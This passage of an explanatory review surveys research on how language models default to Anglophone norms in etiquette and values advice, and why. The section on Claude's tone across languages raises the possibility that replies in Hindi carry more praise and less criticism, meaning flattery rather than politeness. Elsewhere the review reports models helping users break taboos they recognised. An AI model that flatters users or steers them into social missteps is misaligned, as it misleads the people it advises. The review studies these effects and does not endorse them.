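The differences between models are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B kept the most markers, but its outputs were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, so keeping them doesn't necessarily make it the best editor. The researchers also counted markers automatically, checking only whether the words were present. In one text, Qwen3-8B kept "kindly", but the researchers judged that it had reduced the word to generic politeness. No speakers of the three varieties assessed the results, and only 89 texts were in Nigerian English.

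### Suggestions that appear while people write

A model can also influence people's writing before they finish a sentence. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with a key press or ignore.

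The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, their average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% over all four tasks, and from 82.9% to 60.0% on the emails alone. Since 36 of the 65 people who received suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time. The program did barely better than that on the emails, although the sample was small.

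The loss of Indian names and dishes doesn't seem to explain the emails, which had little reason to mention either. Corrected grammar also seems an unlikely cause, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

There is weaker evidence that Indians moved towards Americans rather than both groups moving towards a third style. Suggestions made Indian texts more like unaided American texts, and this effect was larger than the reverse, but both effects were small. Suggestions also supplied 53% of the Indians' text, compared with 42% of the Americans', and this heavier reliance alone could have moved the Indians further.

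One participant writing without suggestions described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps, while another writing with them described family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Agarwal and colleagues warn that Western-style suggestions could also encourage a tone too direct for a boss who expects formality, but they didn't measure whether the emails became less deferential.

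### Do writers want the markers removed?

An Indian who asks for a more professional email to a client in Chicago may want "do the needful" removed because it might sound odd to the client, and many writers would regard "discuss about" as a mistake they want corrected. If so, the model is making edits the writers wanted, and a study that counts every lost marker as erasure counts good editing as harm. Navneet and colleagues can't rule this out, because they took their texts from existing collections and never asked the writers what they wanted.

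Their other two instructions provide a partial answer. The average erasure rate was 11.6% when the researchers asked for a professional tone, 9.3% when they asked only for better clarity and grammar, and still 8.2% when they also told the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions. These averages probably have the same dilution problem as the overall figure, but they should be comparable with each other because the texts were the same. About 70% of the erasure thus remained after an explicit request to avoid it, and a wish to sound professional can't justify that part.

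The experiment with suggestions is also relevant, because none of the participants had asked for a different style. Their choices of which suggestions to accept are poor evidence that they preferred the result, since they were paid a fixed sum for texts of at least 50 words and accepting suggestions helped them finish sooner.

What counts as a professional tone depends on the reader. In an Indian government office, "Respected sir" may be the professional opening, and "Hello" may seem careless. A model that changes "Respected sir" to "Hello" when asked to make an email more professional assumes that the reader prefers "Hello", even if the request didn't say who would read it.

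## Does the default change with the prompt's language or the model's country of origin?

Most research on this question concerns broad values, such as views on religion, divorce and authority, rather than etiquette. The few tests of manners have had mixed results. Prompts in Persian greatly improved models' use of taarof, while prompts in local languages barely improved their estimates of everyday norms in 16 societies.

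Studies of values reveal little about a model's advice on manners, but they can show how models respond to cues that could appear in a prompt on any subject, such as its language or the name of a country. Even these findings apply only loosely to manners, because developers may train models to take a particular line on contested subjects such as homosexuality and have less reason to do so for table manners.

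### Telling a model to answer as someone from a named country

In an early study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT models, in English, the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The prompts told the models to answer as "an average human being", a "typical person" or something similar. The researchers used the answers to place each model on the map as if it were a country, then measured its distance from 107 real countries and territories.

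The models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. The closest country was Australia for GPT-4, the Netherlands for GPT-4 Turbo, and Sweden for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The default values therefore look at least as northern European as Anglophone.

The researchers then repeated the questions, telling the model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. They call this cultural prompting. The table shows the average distance between a model's answers and each country's survey results, without and with cultural prompting.

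| Model | No country named | Country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country cut the average distance by more than a third in the three newest models. The share of countries for which it reduced the distance does not reliably show how large the reduction was, since GPT-3 has one of the highest shares and the smallest improvement. The remaining distance is still considerable, averaging 1.57 for GPT-4o, which is about the distance between its default position and Uruguay.

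The averages hide large differences between countries. When the prompt mentioned the country, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan's values fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Switzerland and Luxembourg had similar increases. GPT-4o may have exaggerated what it associates with Finland, though the distances alone don't show in which direction its answers moved.

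### Language compared with the country's name

Tao and colleagues used only English prompts. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model can express different values in Chinese and in English, but this difference alone doesn't show which language's answers are closer to what Chinese people think. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) separated the effects of changing the language and naming the culture, and compared both with survey results.

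The study put 63 questions to ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the European model Mistral Large, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3 and Qwen. Of these questions, 39 came from the World Values Survey and 24 from Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, which grew out of surveys of a multinational company's employees. The module combines answers into six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). The study covered 11 languages, each paired with one country, such as Dutch with the Netherlands and Arabic with Egypt.

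The main comparison is between three prompts. The first used the local language and told the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". The second also used the local language but asked for the perspective of, say, a Chinese person. The third asked for the same perspective in English. The researchers had also tried specifying no perspective, but models then switched between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure very important and sometimes rated it not at all important because an AI doesn't need any.

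| Prompt | Differences between countries, Hofstede | Differences between countries, World Values Survey | Fit with the intended country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | .10 | .23 | .47 |
| Local language, culture named | .28 | .38 | .57 |
| English, culture named | .53 | .44 | .55 |

All the figures are average correlations with people's answers. The middle columns show whether a model's answers to a question, or its scores on a dimension, rise and fall from country to country as people's do. The last column shows whether, within each country, the model's answers to 23 World Values Survey questions follow the same overall pattern as people's answers.

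Naming a culture in the prompt clearly improves the overall fit more than using its language. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared prompts aimed at a country with prompts aimed at the other ten. Using the country's language raised the correlation by .08 on average. Naming its culture raised it by .16, whether the prompt was in English or the local language, although combining the two did help for some countries. When the prompt named the culture, the correlation for China was .53 in Chinese and .43 in English, while for Russia it was .39 in Russian and .46 in English.

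Neither changing the prompt's language nor asking for a national perspective reliably overcame the default. When the models answered in Chinese as "a human", their answers correlated at .38 with those of Chinese respondents and at .78 with those of Americans. When the Chinese prompt asked for a Chinese person's perspective, the correlations were .53 and .73. When an English prompt asked the models to reply as an Indian person, their answers correlated at .20 with those of Indians and at .67 with those of Germans.

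The models in this study fitted Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States far better than the other seven countries. People in those four countries gave similar answers to one another, so a model that resembles one of them will resemble them all, and the default isn't specifically American. The United States was the only English-speaking country included.

The opposite was true for taarof, where prompting in Persian helped the larger models far more than naming Iran. This may be because the tasks differ. A survey question calls for facts about a population, which English texts often state outright, while a reply to a taxi driver calls for the phrases that Persian speakers use. No study has tested this explanation. The survey results support naming the country when asking about its customs, but prompting in its language may still help with the wording.

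### Why a different answer need not be a better one

When a model gives different answers in Arabic and Dutch, the difference may come from quirks of translation or of the rating scale rather than from cultural knowledge. Such quirks bring the model's answers closer to those of local people only by chance.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured how much answers varied across countries by dividing the standard deviation by the average. On Hofstede's questions, the result was .21 when only the language changed and .15 when the prompt stayed in English and only the named culture changed. Changing the language moved the answers more, but the resulting differences between countries correlated with the real ones at only .10, compared with .53 when the named culture changed.

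One question asked how important religion is, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Egyptians averaged 1.03 and Chinese respondents 3.25. When the prompt's language was the only cue to the country, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 1.00 in Arabic and 3.17 in Chinese, close to both averages. DeepSeek V3 answered 3.50 in Arabic and 3.00 in Chinese, so it rated religion as less important in the language of the more religious country. Both models would seem culturally responsive if we checked only whether their answers changed with the language.

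Naming a culture in the prompt can also make answers less accurate by pushing them towards a cliché. Only 25% of Japanese respondents put hard work among the five most important qualities for children to learn at home, the lowest share in the study. The models chose it 51% of the time when the prompt was simply written in Japanese, and 72% to 73% when it asked for a Japanese person's view. Asked about an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields.

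The same list of qualities includes "good manners", the survey item closest to etiquette. On average, 75% of people chose it, while models chose it 48% of the time. The gap was widest for the Netherlands, where 81% of people chose manners and models answering for the country did so 17% of the time. For China, the figures were 84% and 26%. Iran was the only country for which models chose manners more often than people did. Models may have chosen "tolerance and respect for other people" instead, an option that partly overlaps with manners and that they chose 92% of the time. The item measures how much weight people give to manners in raising children, so it can't show whether a model can correctly describe good manners in the Netherlands or China.

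The study reports no statistical tests, and pairing one language with one country is crude for Arabic and especially for English, which people use worldwide. The models date from 2024 or earlier. But the tests on everyday norms support the same conclusion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale likewise warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a model that can communicate in a language doesn't necessarily represent the culture appropriately.

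### Do Chinese models default to Chinese values?

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about moral concerns, then compared their answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting them in Chinese, or telling them to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the difference only slightly. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral didn't stand out from the American models.

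In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 and to OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) In both English and Chinese, each model answered with no country named, as an American, and as a Chinese person. The researchers added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's scores on the six dimensions, and called a total of 90 or less a strong match.

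In English with no country named, both DeepSeek models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 strongly matched the United States. DeepSeek V3 was the closest, with a score of 68.5 (lower scores mean a closer match). Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when they answered in Chinese as a Chinese person. The only strong match with China came from an American model, GPT-4.1, which scored 89.25 when prompted in Chinese. In English with no country named, GPT-4 was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75), though not close to either.

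Switching from English to Chinese reduced the sum of the six models' distances to China by 15%. Asking in English for a Chinese person's answers reduced it by 30%, and asking for them in Chinese reduced it by 22%. Here too, the explicit instruction worked better than the language change, and it worked best in English.

These distances depend on constants that the researchers had to choose. Hofstede's formula for each dimension includes a constant that shifts all the scores up or down, and Luther and Brown chose values that put their results between 0 and 100 or centred them on 50. The constants behind the published country scores are unknown, so Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared only relative differences. The United States scores far higher than China on individualism, so a different constant for that dimension would move every model towards one country and away from the other. The claim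 that DeepSeek is closer to the United States therefore needs support from other questionnaires. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* provides that support for Chinese models in general.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, also used Hofstede's questionnaire, with five American and five Chinese models, 20 countries and 20 languages. Every prompt told the model to answer as an average person from a named country, so the study tests how well models represent countries and not what they do by default. Its measure is:

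deviation ratio = distance of the country's real scores from the world average ÷ distance of the model's scores from the country's real scores

The division keeps a model from scoring well on a country like India just because that country's scores are close to the average. The United States had the highest ratio, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. China's was 0.87. The Chinese models represented American values better than the American models did, with both English and Chinese prompts.

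A model that gave the world average for every country would have a ratio of 1. By the published formula, the models did worse than that for 15 of the 20 countries, including China. Part of the error may again come from Hofstede's constants, because the measure compares absolute scores. The result supports the claim that models represent most countries poorly more strongly than the claim that Chinese models are more American than American ones.

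There is some evidence on the other side. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) measured models' values through their responses to debate statements. When prompted in Chinese, Qwen closely matched Chinese values on all of Hofstede's dimensions. DeepSeek differed on some, including power distance, where it scored low like the American models, but the paper concludes that the two models together closely reflect Chinese values. The Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American ones in English, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the developer's country from that of the language. The results do suggest that findings for one Chinese model may not hold for another, and that questionnaires may miss something that debate statements bring out.

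The little evidence on manners suggests that having a Chinese developer makes little difference. Qwen 3.5's advice favored Anglophone customs about as much as Llama's and Gemma's did, and DeepSeek V3 was no better at taarof in English than the American models. But the first test compared Anglophone countries with all others, and the second covered only Iran. A Chinese model could share the Anglophone default and still know Chinese table manners better than American models do, especially when the user writes in Chinese.

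### Claude's tone in 20 languages

Questionnaires leave out most of what users notice, such as whether a reply is encouraging or blunt. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined 309,815 real conversations in which users asked for something subjective, such as feedback or advice. The sample covered three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The conversations came from two weeks in May, according to *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026).

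"Values" here means qualities that Claude's replies express, such as encouragement, accuracy or brevity. An automated tool used Claude to mark which of 339 values appeared in each conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to occur together and summarised them on four axes, each running between two groups of values. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, so that differences between languages wouldn't just reflect what people asked about.

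Claude's replies differed most between languages in how warm or rigorous they were. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite phrasing, humor and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was also most accommodating in Arabic, most cautious in English and most ready to admit its own errors in Dutch. In Anthropic's example, two people ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

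The four axes capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so they leave most of the differences between conversations unexplained. The adjustments may also have missed differences between users, since people who write to Claude in Hindi may differ from those who write in Russian in age, profession or how they phrase a request. And because Claude did the labelling, the results depend on how it interprets politeness in each language. Some languages, like Bangla and Hindi, build respect into their grammar. If Claude counted such forms as warmth, it could have rated a reply as unusually warm when Hindi speakers would find it merely correct.

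The study compared Claude's replies across languages, but not with what speakers of each language consider polite. Claude may be warmer in Hindi because it is following Hindi conversational norms. Or Anthropic's training, which may work best in languages with plenty of data, could have less effect in Hindi, so that Hindi users get more praise and less criticism than the company intends. Anthropic says it doesn't yet know what causes the differences or how much of the variation is desirable. Hindi speakers would have to judge the replies to determine whether they are polite or flattering.

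## How do training data and training methods produce the default?

Anthropic has full access to Claude's training and still doesn't know why Claude's tone varies by language. Outside researchers have less information because, as *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out, the makers of commercial models no longer disclose what their training data contains. They instead study public collections of web text and open models whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. From these sources, they can tell fairly well what goes into some models, but they learn much less about which part of it causes the default.

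### How much of the text is English, or American

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web, which developers then filter. The table shows six languages' shares of the October 2025 crawl. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) lists these shares alongside estimates of how many people speak each language.

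| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,528 | 44.8% |
| Japanese | 126 | 5.2% |
| Chinese | 1,184 | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.19% |
| Basque | 0.8 | 0.03% |
| Hausa | 94 | 0.003% |

Japanese has 27 times Hindi's share but only about a fifth as many speakers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* also puts English near half, at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, although OBDILCI, an observatory of languages online, considers W3Techs biased on this question. Developers can also train models on a far higher share of English than the web contains. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) cites English shares of about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2. Both models are old, and no comparable figures are public for the leading commercial ones.

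Web pages are harder to count by country than by language. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by the ending of the web address, such as .de for Germany. In 2026 this method puts 29.7% of pages in Europe, 8.9% in Asia, 3.0% in South America and 0.6% in Africa. North America gets 1.6%, because American sites mostly use endings such as .com. The 45% of pages on .com and .net sites could come from anywhere.

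In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) searched the web addresses of 30.9 billion documents from two public training collections for further clues to their country of origin. They could link only 25.6% to a country. The largest group was English text from the United Kingdom, presumably because .uk is easy to recognise. Among pages that declared a region, only 41% of the researchers' most trusted labels matched it. There is therefore no reliable figure for how much pretraining text comes from the United States.

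Spelling and vocabulary are an indirect measure of how American the training data is. Nayeem and Rafiei counted 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining collections. American forms were more common in every collection, averaging 73% to 87% for spelling and 61% to 75% for vocabulary. But many people outside the United States learn American spelling, and writers in India, Nigeria and Australia often follow British conventions, so the percentages don't show which countries the writers came from. Some of the American lean comes from the kinds of text collected. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the English part of C4, a filtered collection based on Common Crawl, is heavy in Wikipedia articles, patents and American news.

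These figures fit a broadly Anglophone default that leans American. They can't show that the training text causes it, because none of them measures how often the text describes manners.

### Customs that nobody writes down

People rarely explain a custom they expect readers to share. An American writing about a birthday party will mention that her friend opened the present and loved it, but not that Americans open presents in front of the person who gave them. A travel writer in Jakarta is more likely to explain the Indonesian custom, because it is new to the reader.

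This habit can produce a default even without any explicit claim about what is normal. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 stories about presents. In 900 of them people open the present at once, and only 10 of these mention the country. The other 100 are set in Indonesia, where people wait to open it, and 60 of these mention the country. Of the 930 stories that don't mention a country, 890, or 96%, have someone opening the present at once. A model that learns to predict such text will treat opening the present at once as what people generally do, and waiting as an Indonesian custom. The uneven labelling strengthens the default, because the majority custom appears in 90% of all the stories but in 96% of the ones that resemble a prompt with no country.

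The 60 labelled stories can also mislead if foreigners wrote most of them, because those writers will have concentrated on what surprised them, and later writers may have copied their mistakes. A model could then describe Indonesia as a visitor would when the prompt names the country, and describe another country's customs when it doesn't.

All of this is an inference from how people write. No one has counted how often web text states, shows or misreports a custom, and Al Ghussin and colleagues warn that their topic labels can't capture tacit knowledge or the norms of interaction. Some of their results do suggest that the written record can be narrow. They grouped documents by language and country, and in 34% of the groups large enough to analyse, more than half of the documents came from a single website. A model may therefore learn about such a place largely from one site.

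In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the cultural content of 5.6 million training examples and user conversations. Among English web documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 18.1% concerned the United States, 8.3% India, 4.5% the United Kingdom, 4.4% Australia and 3.4% Canada. The United States comes first, but its share seems too small to explain the default. We would expect this if models learn American customs mostly from text that doesn't say where it is set.

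The crawl also misses much of the writing in which people discuss manners informally. It leaves out pages that require a login, and so a lot of social media, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). This may partly explain why models handled strangers better than nieces and aunts in Bangla.

### Datasets built to teach norms

Researchers have also tried to teach models norms directly. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), they gathered descriptions of everyday situations and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write and judge a rule of thumb for each. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) lists four sources for the situations: the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they were in the wrong; a forum for confessions; the American advice column Dear Abby; and a collection of very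 short stories about everyday life. Nearly all the workers had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The public version of the dataset has no information about the workers, so later researchers had to ask its creators for the workers' age, gender and income.

The choice of sources matters as much as the choice of workers. People write to advice columns when they are unsure or in a dispute, so a dataset built from those columns includes many quarrels over wedding invitations but few courtesies that nobody questions.

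Jiang and colleagues released Delphi in 2021, trained on about 1.7 million judgments they compiled from Social Chemistry 101 and several similar datasets. A user could type in an action and get a verdict such as "it's rude". NormBank, by Ziems and colleagues (2023), has about 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting and to people's roles, so a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant can have different rules. Liu and colleagues say such collections mostly cover Western norms.

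*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested whose judgments such resources match. In the study, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries judged examples from existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101, and the researchers compared their answers with the datasets' labels and with the output of models such as Delphi. The labels and models agreed most with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. The volunteers found the study online, so they weren't a representative sample of their countries, but the result is what one would expect from the workers' backgrounds.

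These datasets are now mainly of historical interest, because current leading models are not known to train on any of them, though developers disclose too little to rule it out. The posts and columns used to build Social Chemistry 101 may matter more than its labels, because any that were publicly readable online could also have entered pretraining text.

### What instruction and preference data contain

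Sahu and colleagues also compared cultural content at different stages of training. They found it in 65.0% of documents from a pretraining collection, 12.1% of prompts in an instruction-tuning dataset, 17.9% in a preference dataset and 0.8% in a dataset for training models to reason. They describe this as a funnel in which culture drops out as training proceeds.

The drop is probably real but smaller than it looks. The researchers labelled whole web pages for pretraining but only the user's prompts for the later stages, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a dish. They also sampled up to 100,000 English pages and 10,000 from each other language, so English made up only about an eighth of the pretraining sample. English would make up far more of an actual pretraining mix, and the share of cultural content could be different.

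Subject matter explains much of the decline. Mathematics accounted for 42% of the instruction prompts and 89% of the reasoning prompts, and few mathematics problems involve social norms. But cultural content also fell within the humanities and arts, from 88% of the web pages to 49% of the instruction prompts and 36% of the preference prompts. At every stage, most of the cultural content consisted of facts and names, such as holidays and foods, rather than how people behave towards one another.

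The data used for instruction and preference training also leans American. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million American or British forms in 21 public datasets of this kind, and 76% were American. The share was 81% in the datasets on preferences and safety. These figures measure the variety of English in the examples, not the social norms the examples reflect.

### Which countries benefit from tuning

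*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) studied this later training by comparing nine versions of two small models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, before and after tuning. In one test, a model read a conversation from a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English.

The base models did about equally badly on American, Nigerian and Indian conversations. Instruction tuning improved results on all three, but most on the American ones. One version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between the three groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1, which resembles the widening gap between English-speaking and African-Islamic countries in NormAd. Preference tuning added much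 less than instruction tuning. The game tests whether a model can follow a conversation, so its results are weak evidence about the model's manners.

Ryan and colleagues also tested opinions, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They scored a model's agreement with each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its answers and those of the country's people, so a higher score means closer agreement. They then subtracted the other country's score from the American one:

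American advantage = agreement with the United States − agreement with the other country

The United States' advantage over Jordan in agreement with Llama 2's answers grew from 0.3 points in the base version to 4.5 in the chat version, and its advantage over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Its advantage over Nigeria went from −2.5 to 3.5, meaning the base model's answers had agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans. The advantage over Germany and Australia did not change significantly, so tuning seems to have moved the models towards a group of countries that includes the United States. The shifts are small, and a base model's answers to multiple-choice questions may reflect trouble with the format as much as any opinion.

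Some preference training uses a reward model, a separate program that scores responses so that the language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. Ryan and colleagues tested the Starling reward model on 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, with 181 countries as possible answers. On average, it ranked the United States above every country except Morocco. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking correlated at .93 with Americans' preferences.

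Yet the language model trained with these scores still ranked countries much as its base model did. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the tuning included no questions about countries, so the reward model could not influence those answers. If the same holds for etiquette, annotators' views on presents or greetings will have little direct effect unless the tuning data includes questions about those topics.

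### Why models keep mentioning Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues studied which countries models mention when they can choose. They wrote 1,320 questions on culture, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. Each prompt named no place and told the model to pick one. GPT-4o mini then extracted the countries from eight models' replies. It was right in 98% of the 264 cases the researchers checked by hand, although these covered only four of the 24 languages.

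In 43% to 78% of replies, models chose a country where the prompt's language is official. Among other countries, five of the eight models mentioned Japan most. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned Japan 2,701 times and the United States 1,074 times. GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R mentioned the United States most, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two equally often. The word "obsessed" in the title is a little strong, since Japan appeared in only about 5% of replies to prompts in languages other than Japanese. In 10,560 English replies, however, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

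To find where this comes from, the researchers compared base models with their tuned versions, in English only. They measured how evenly a model spreads its mentions over countries, using normalized entropy:

evenness = −Σ (p × log p) ÷ log n

Here p is a country's share of the mentions and n is the number of countries. A model that named four countries equally often would score 1. If it named one country 70% of the time and the other three 10% of the time each, it would score 0.68.

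After tuning, mentions were spread less evenly across countries in seven of eight pairs of models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. In the other pair, the smaller Gemma 2, evenness rose by 0.01. Mentions became more concentrated on Japan and the United States, even though most of the tuned models named more countries overall. The OLMo models show when the change happened, because their developers also release a version from between the two main stages of tuning.

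| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

In all four, the large drop came with instruction tuning, and later training changed little or partly reversed it. The preference for Japan may have existed before tuning. The base models already mentioned Japan and the United States fairly often, and tuning may simply have made their most common answers more frequent. The base models also received the questions as sentences to complete, so part of the difference may come from the prompt format.

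The instruction data doesn't obviously explain the result for Japan. Sahu and colleagues labelled Dolci, OLMo 3's instruction-tuning dataset, and found that India came up most often in its cultural prompts. But they didn't label the responses, from which a model learns what to write.

Whatever the reason a model often mentions a country, it may not apply that country's norms. Models prompted in English often mention Japan, but the advice in CultureLens had people use first names and fill silences in meetings, which does not fit Japanese norms. A prompt that asks for an example of culture invites the model to pick a place that people write about as distinctive, while a prompt about a colleague's mistakes invites it to say what people normally do.

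### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or a learned style

Sahu and colleagues argue that developers can't bring out cultural knowledge that the training data never supplied, which is surely right for rarely described places. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traced what OLMo-7B wrote about 110 cultures back to its training text. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appeared often in the text, and none for some rare ones. Al Ghussin and colleagues found only 546 documents for Chichewa in Malawi, compared with 1.33 billion for English in the United Kingdom.

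But missing knowledge can't account for most of the default. In CultureLens, naming the country removed roughly two thirds of the gap between Anglophone and other countries, even though the name gives the model no new information about that country's customs.

Several results suggest instead that models have knowledge they don't use. Larger models followed taarof far better when prompted in Persian, and models helped users break taboos that the models recognised when asked directly. Sahu and colleagues mainly argue that data is missing, but one of their experiments also suggests unused knowledge. They trained a small base model on the same instruction data twice, once unchanged and once with labels giving each example's country, subject and type of cultural content. With the labels, accuracy on NormAd rose from 65.4% to 73.4%, though it fell by one point on a test of everyday cultural facts.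 The examples were the same in both runs, but the labels added some information about which place each one concerned. Training an already tuned model further on only the cultural examples raised its NormAd score by just 0.2 points.

A model's failure to use what it knows about other countries' norms explains why it doesn't correct its default, but not why that default is Anglophone. The default could come from training on stories that don't say where they take place, or from a style learned from the people who write and rate responses. Ryan and colleagues note that the annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. They also note that most later datasets of human preferences don't report who the annotators were.

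The evidence for a learned style is mostly circumstantial. Instruction tuning helped most with American English, and tuning moved models' opinions towards the United States and away from Jordan, China and Nigeria. But the annotators' home countries can't be the direct cause in many of these models. Three of the four tuned models at the center of Ryan and colleagues' study learned their preferences from GPT-4's ratings rather than people's. A style could still pass from one model to another through such ratings. That might help explain why Chinese models answer questionnaires like Americans, but so might the web text they share with American models.

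Tuning may also keep a model from producing some content without changing what it has learned. Liu and colleagues found that the norms GPT-4o wrote for other countries contained fewer stereotypes than those written by people. But when asked whether people from a country would agree with a stereotyped norm, GPT-4o predicted that they would. The researchers attribute the difference to safety training, which they couldn't inspect.

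Most plausibly, pretraining supplies the Anglophone default and instruction tuning makes models express it more consistently. To test the role of annotators, researchers would need to tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with responses written by people in different countries, and then compare the models' advice. Ryan and colleagues and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues both worked with models that developers had already trained, and those models differed in data, methods and annotators at once.

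## Should a model follow the norms of the user's place?

Developers could probably change the default through training, but it is less clear what they should replace it with. The relevant customs usually depend on where the situation takes place and who else is involved, and the user's location is only a clue to that. Someone in Ohio meeting her husband's parents in Jakarta for the first time needs to know Indonesian customs, and an office worker in Jakarta writing to a client in Chicago may need American ones.

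### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a host in Jakarta tells a model in English that a guest has just handed her a wrapped present, and asks whether to open it now. She doesn't mention her country, and the model could handle that in five ways.

| Approach | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Keep a fixed default | "Yes, open it. Your guest will want to see your reaction." |
| State the assumption | "In the United States you would normally open it now, but customs differ elsewhere." |
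| Ask | "Which country are you in?" |
| Follow the inferred place | "Thank your guest and put it aside for later." |
| Describe several norms | "Americans usually open presents at once, while Indonesians usually wait. Which would your guest expect?" |

The fixed default works well for users who share its norms, but everyone else risks getting bad advice without warning. Stating which norms the answer assumes adds that warning in a few words, although the host in Jakarta still doesn't know what to do. The model must also identify its own assumption, which the small models in CultureLens seldom seemed to do.

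Asking gets the missing information, but the host has a guest standing in front of her. The question is also pointless where customs hardly differ, as with shouting at a funeral. A model should ask if:

chance that the assumed place is wrong × chance that the custom differs in the real one × cost of bad advice > cost of asking

Suppose a model is 80% sure that the host is in the United States, half of all other countries have a different custom, and bad advice does 20 times as much harm as a question. The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × 20, or 2, and the right side is 1, so the model should ask. If only 5% of other countries had a different custom, the left side would be 0.2 and the model should just answer. Models are likely to underestimate the second term, the share of other countries with a different custom, because they make societies look more alike than they are. A model that relied on its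 own estimates would therefore ask too rarely.

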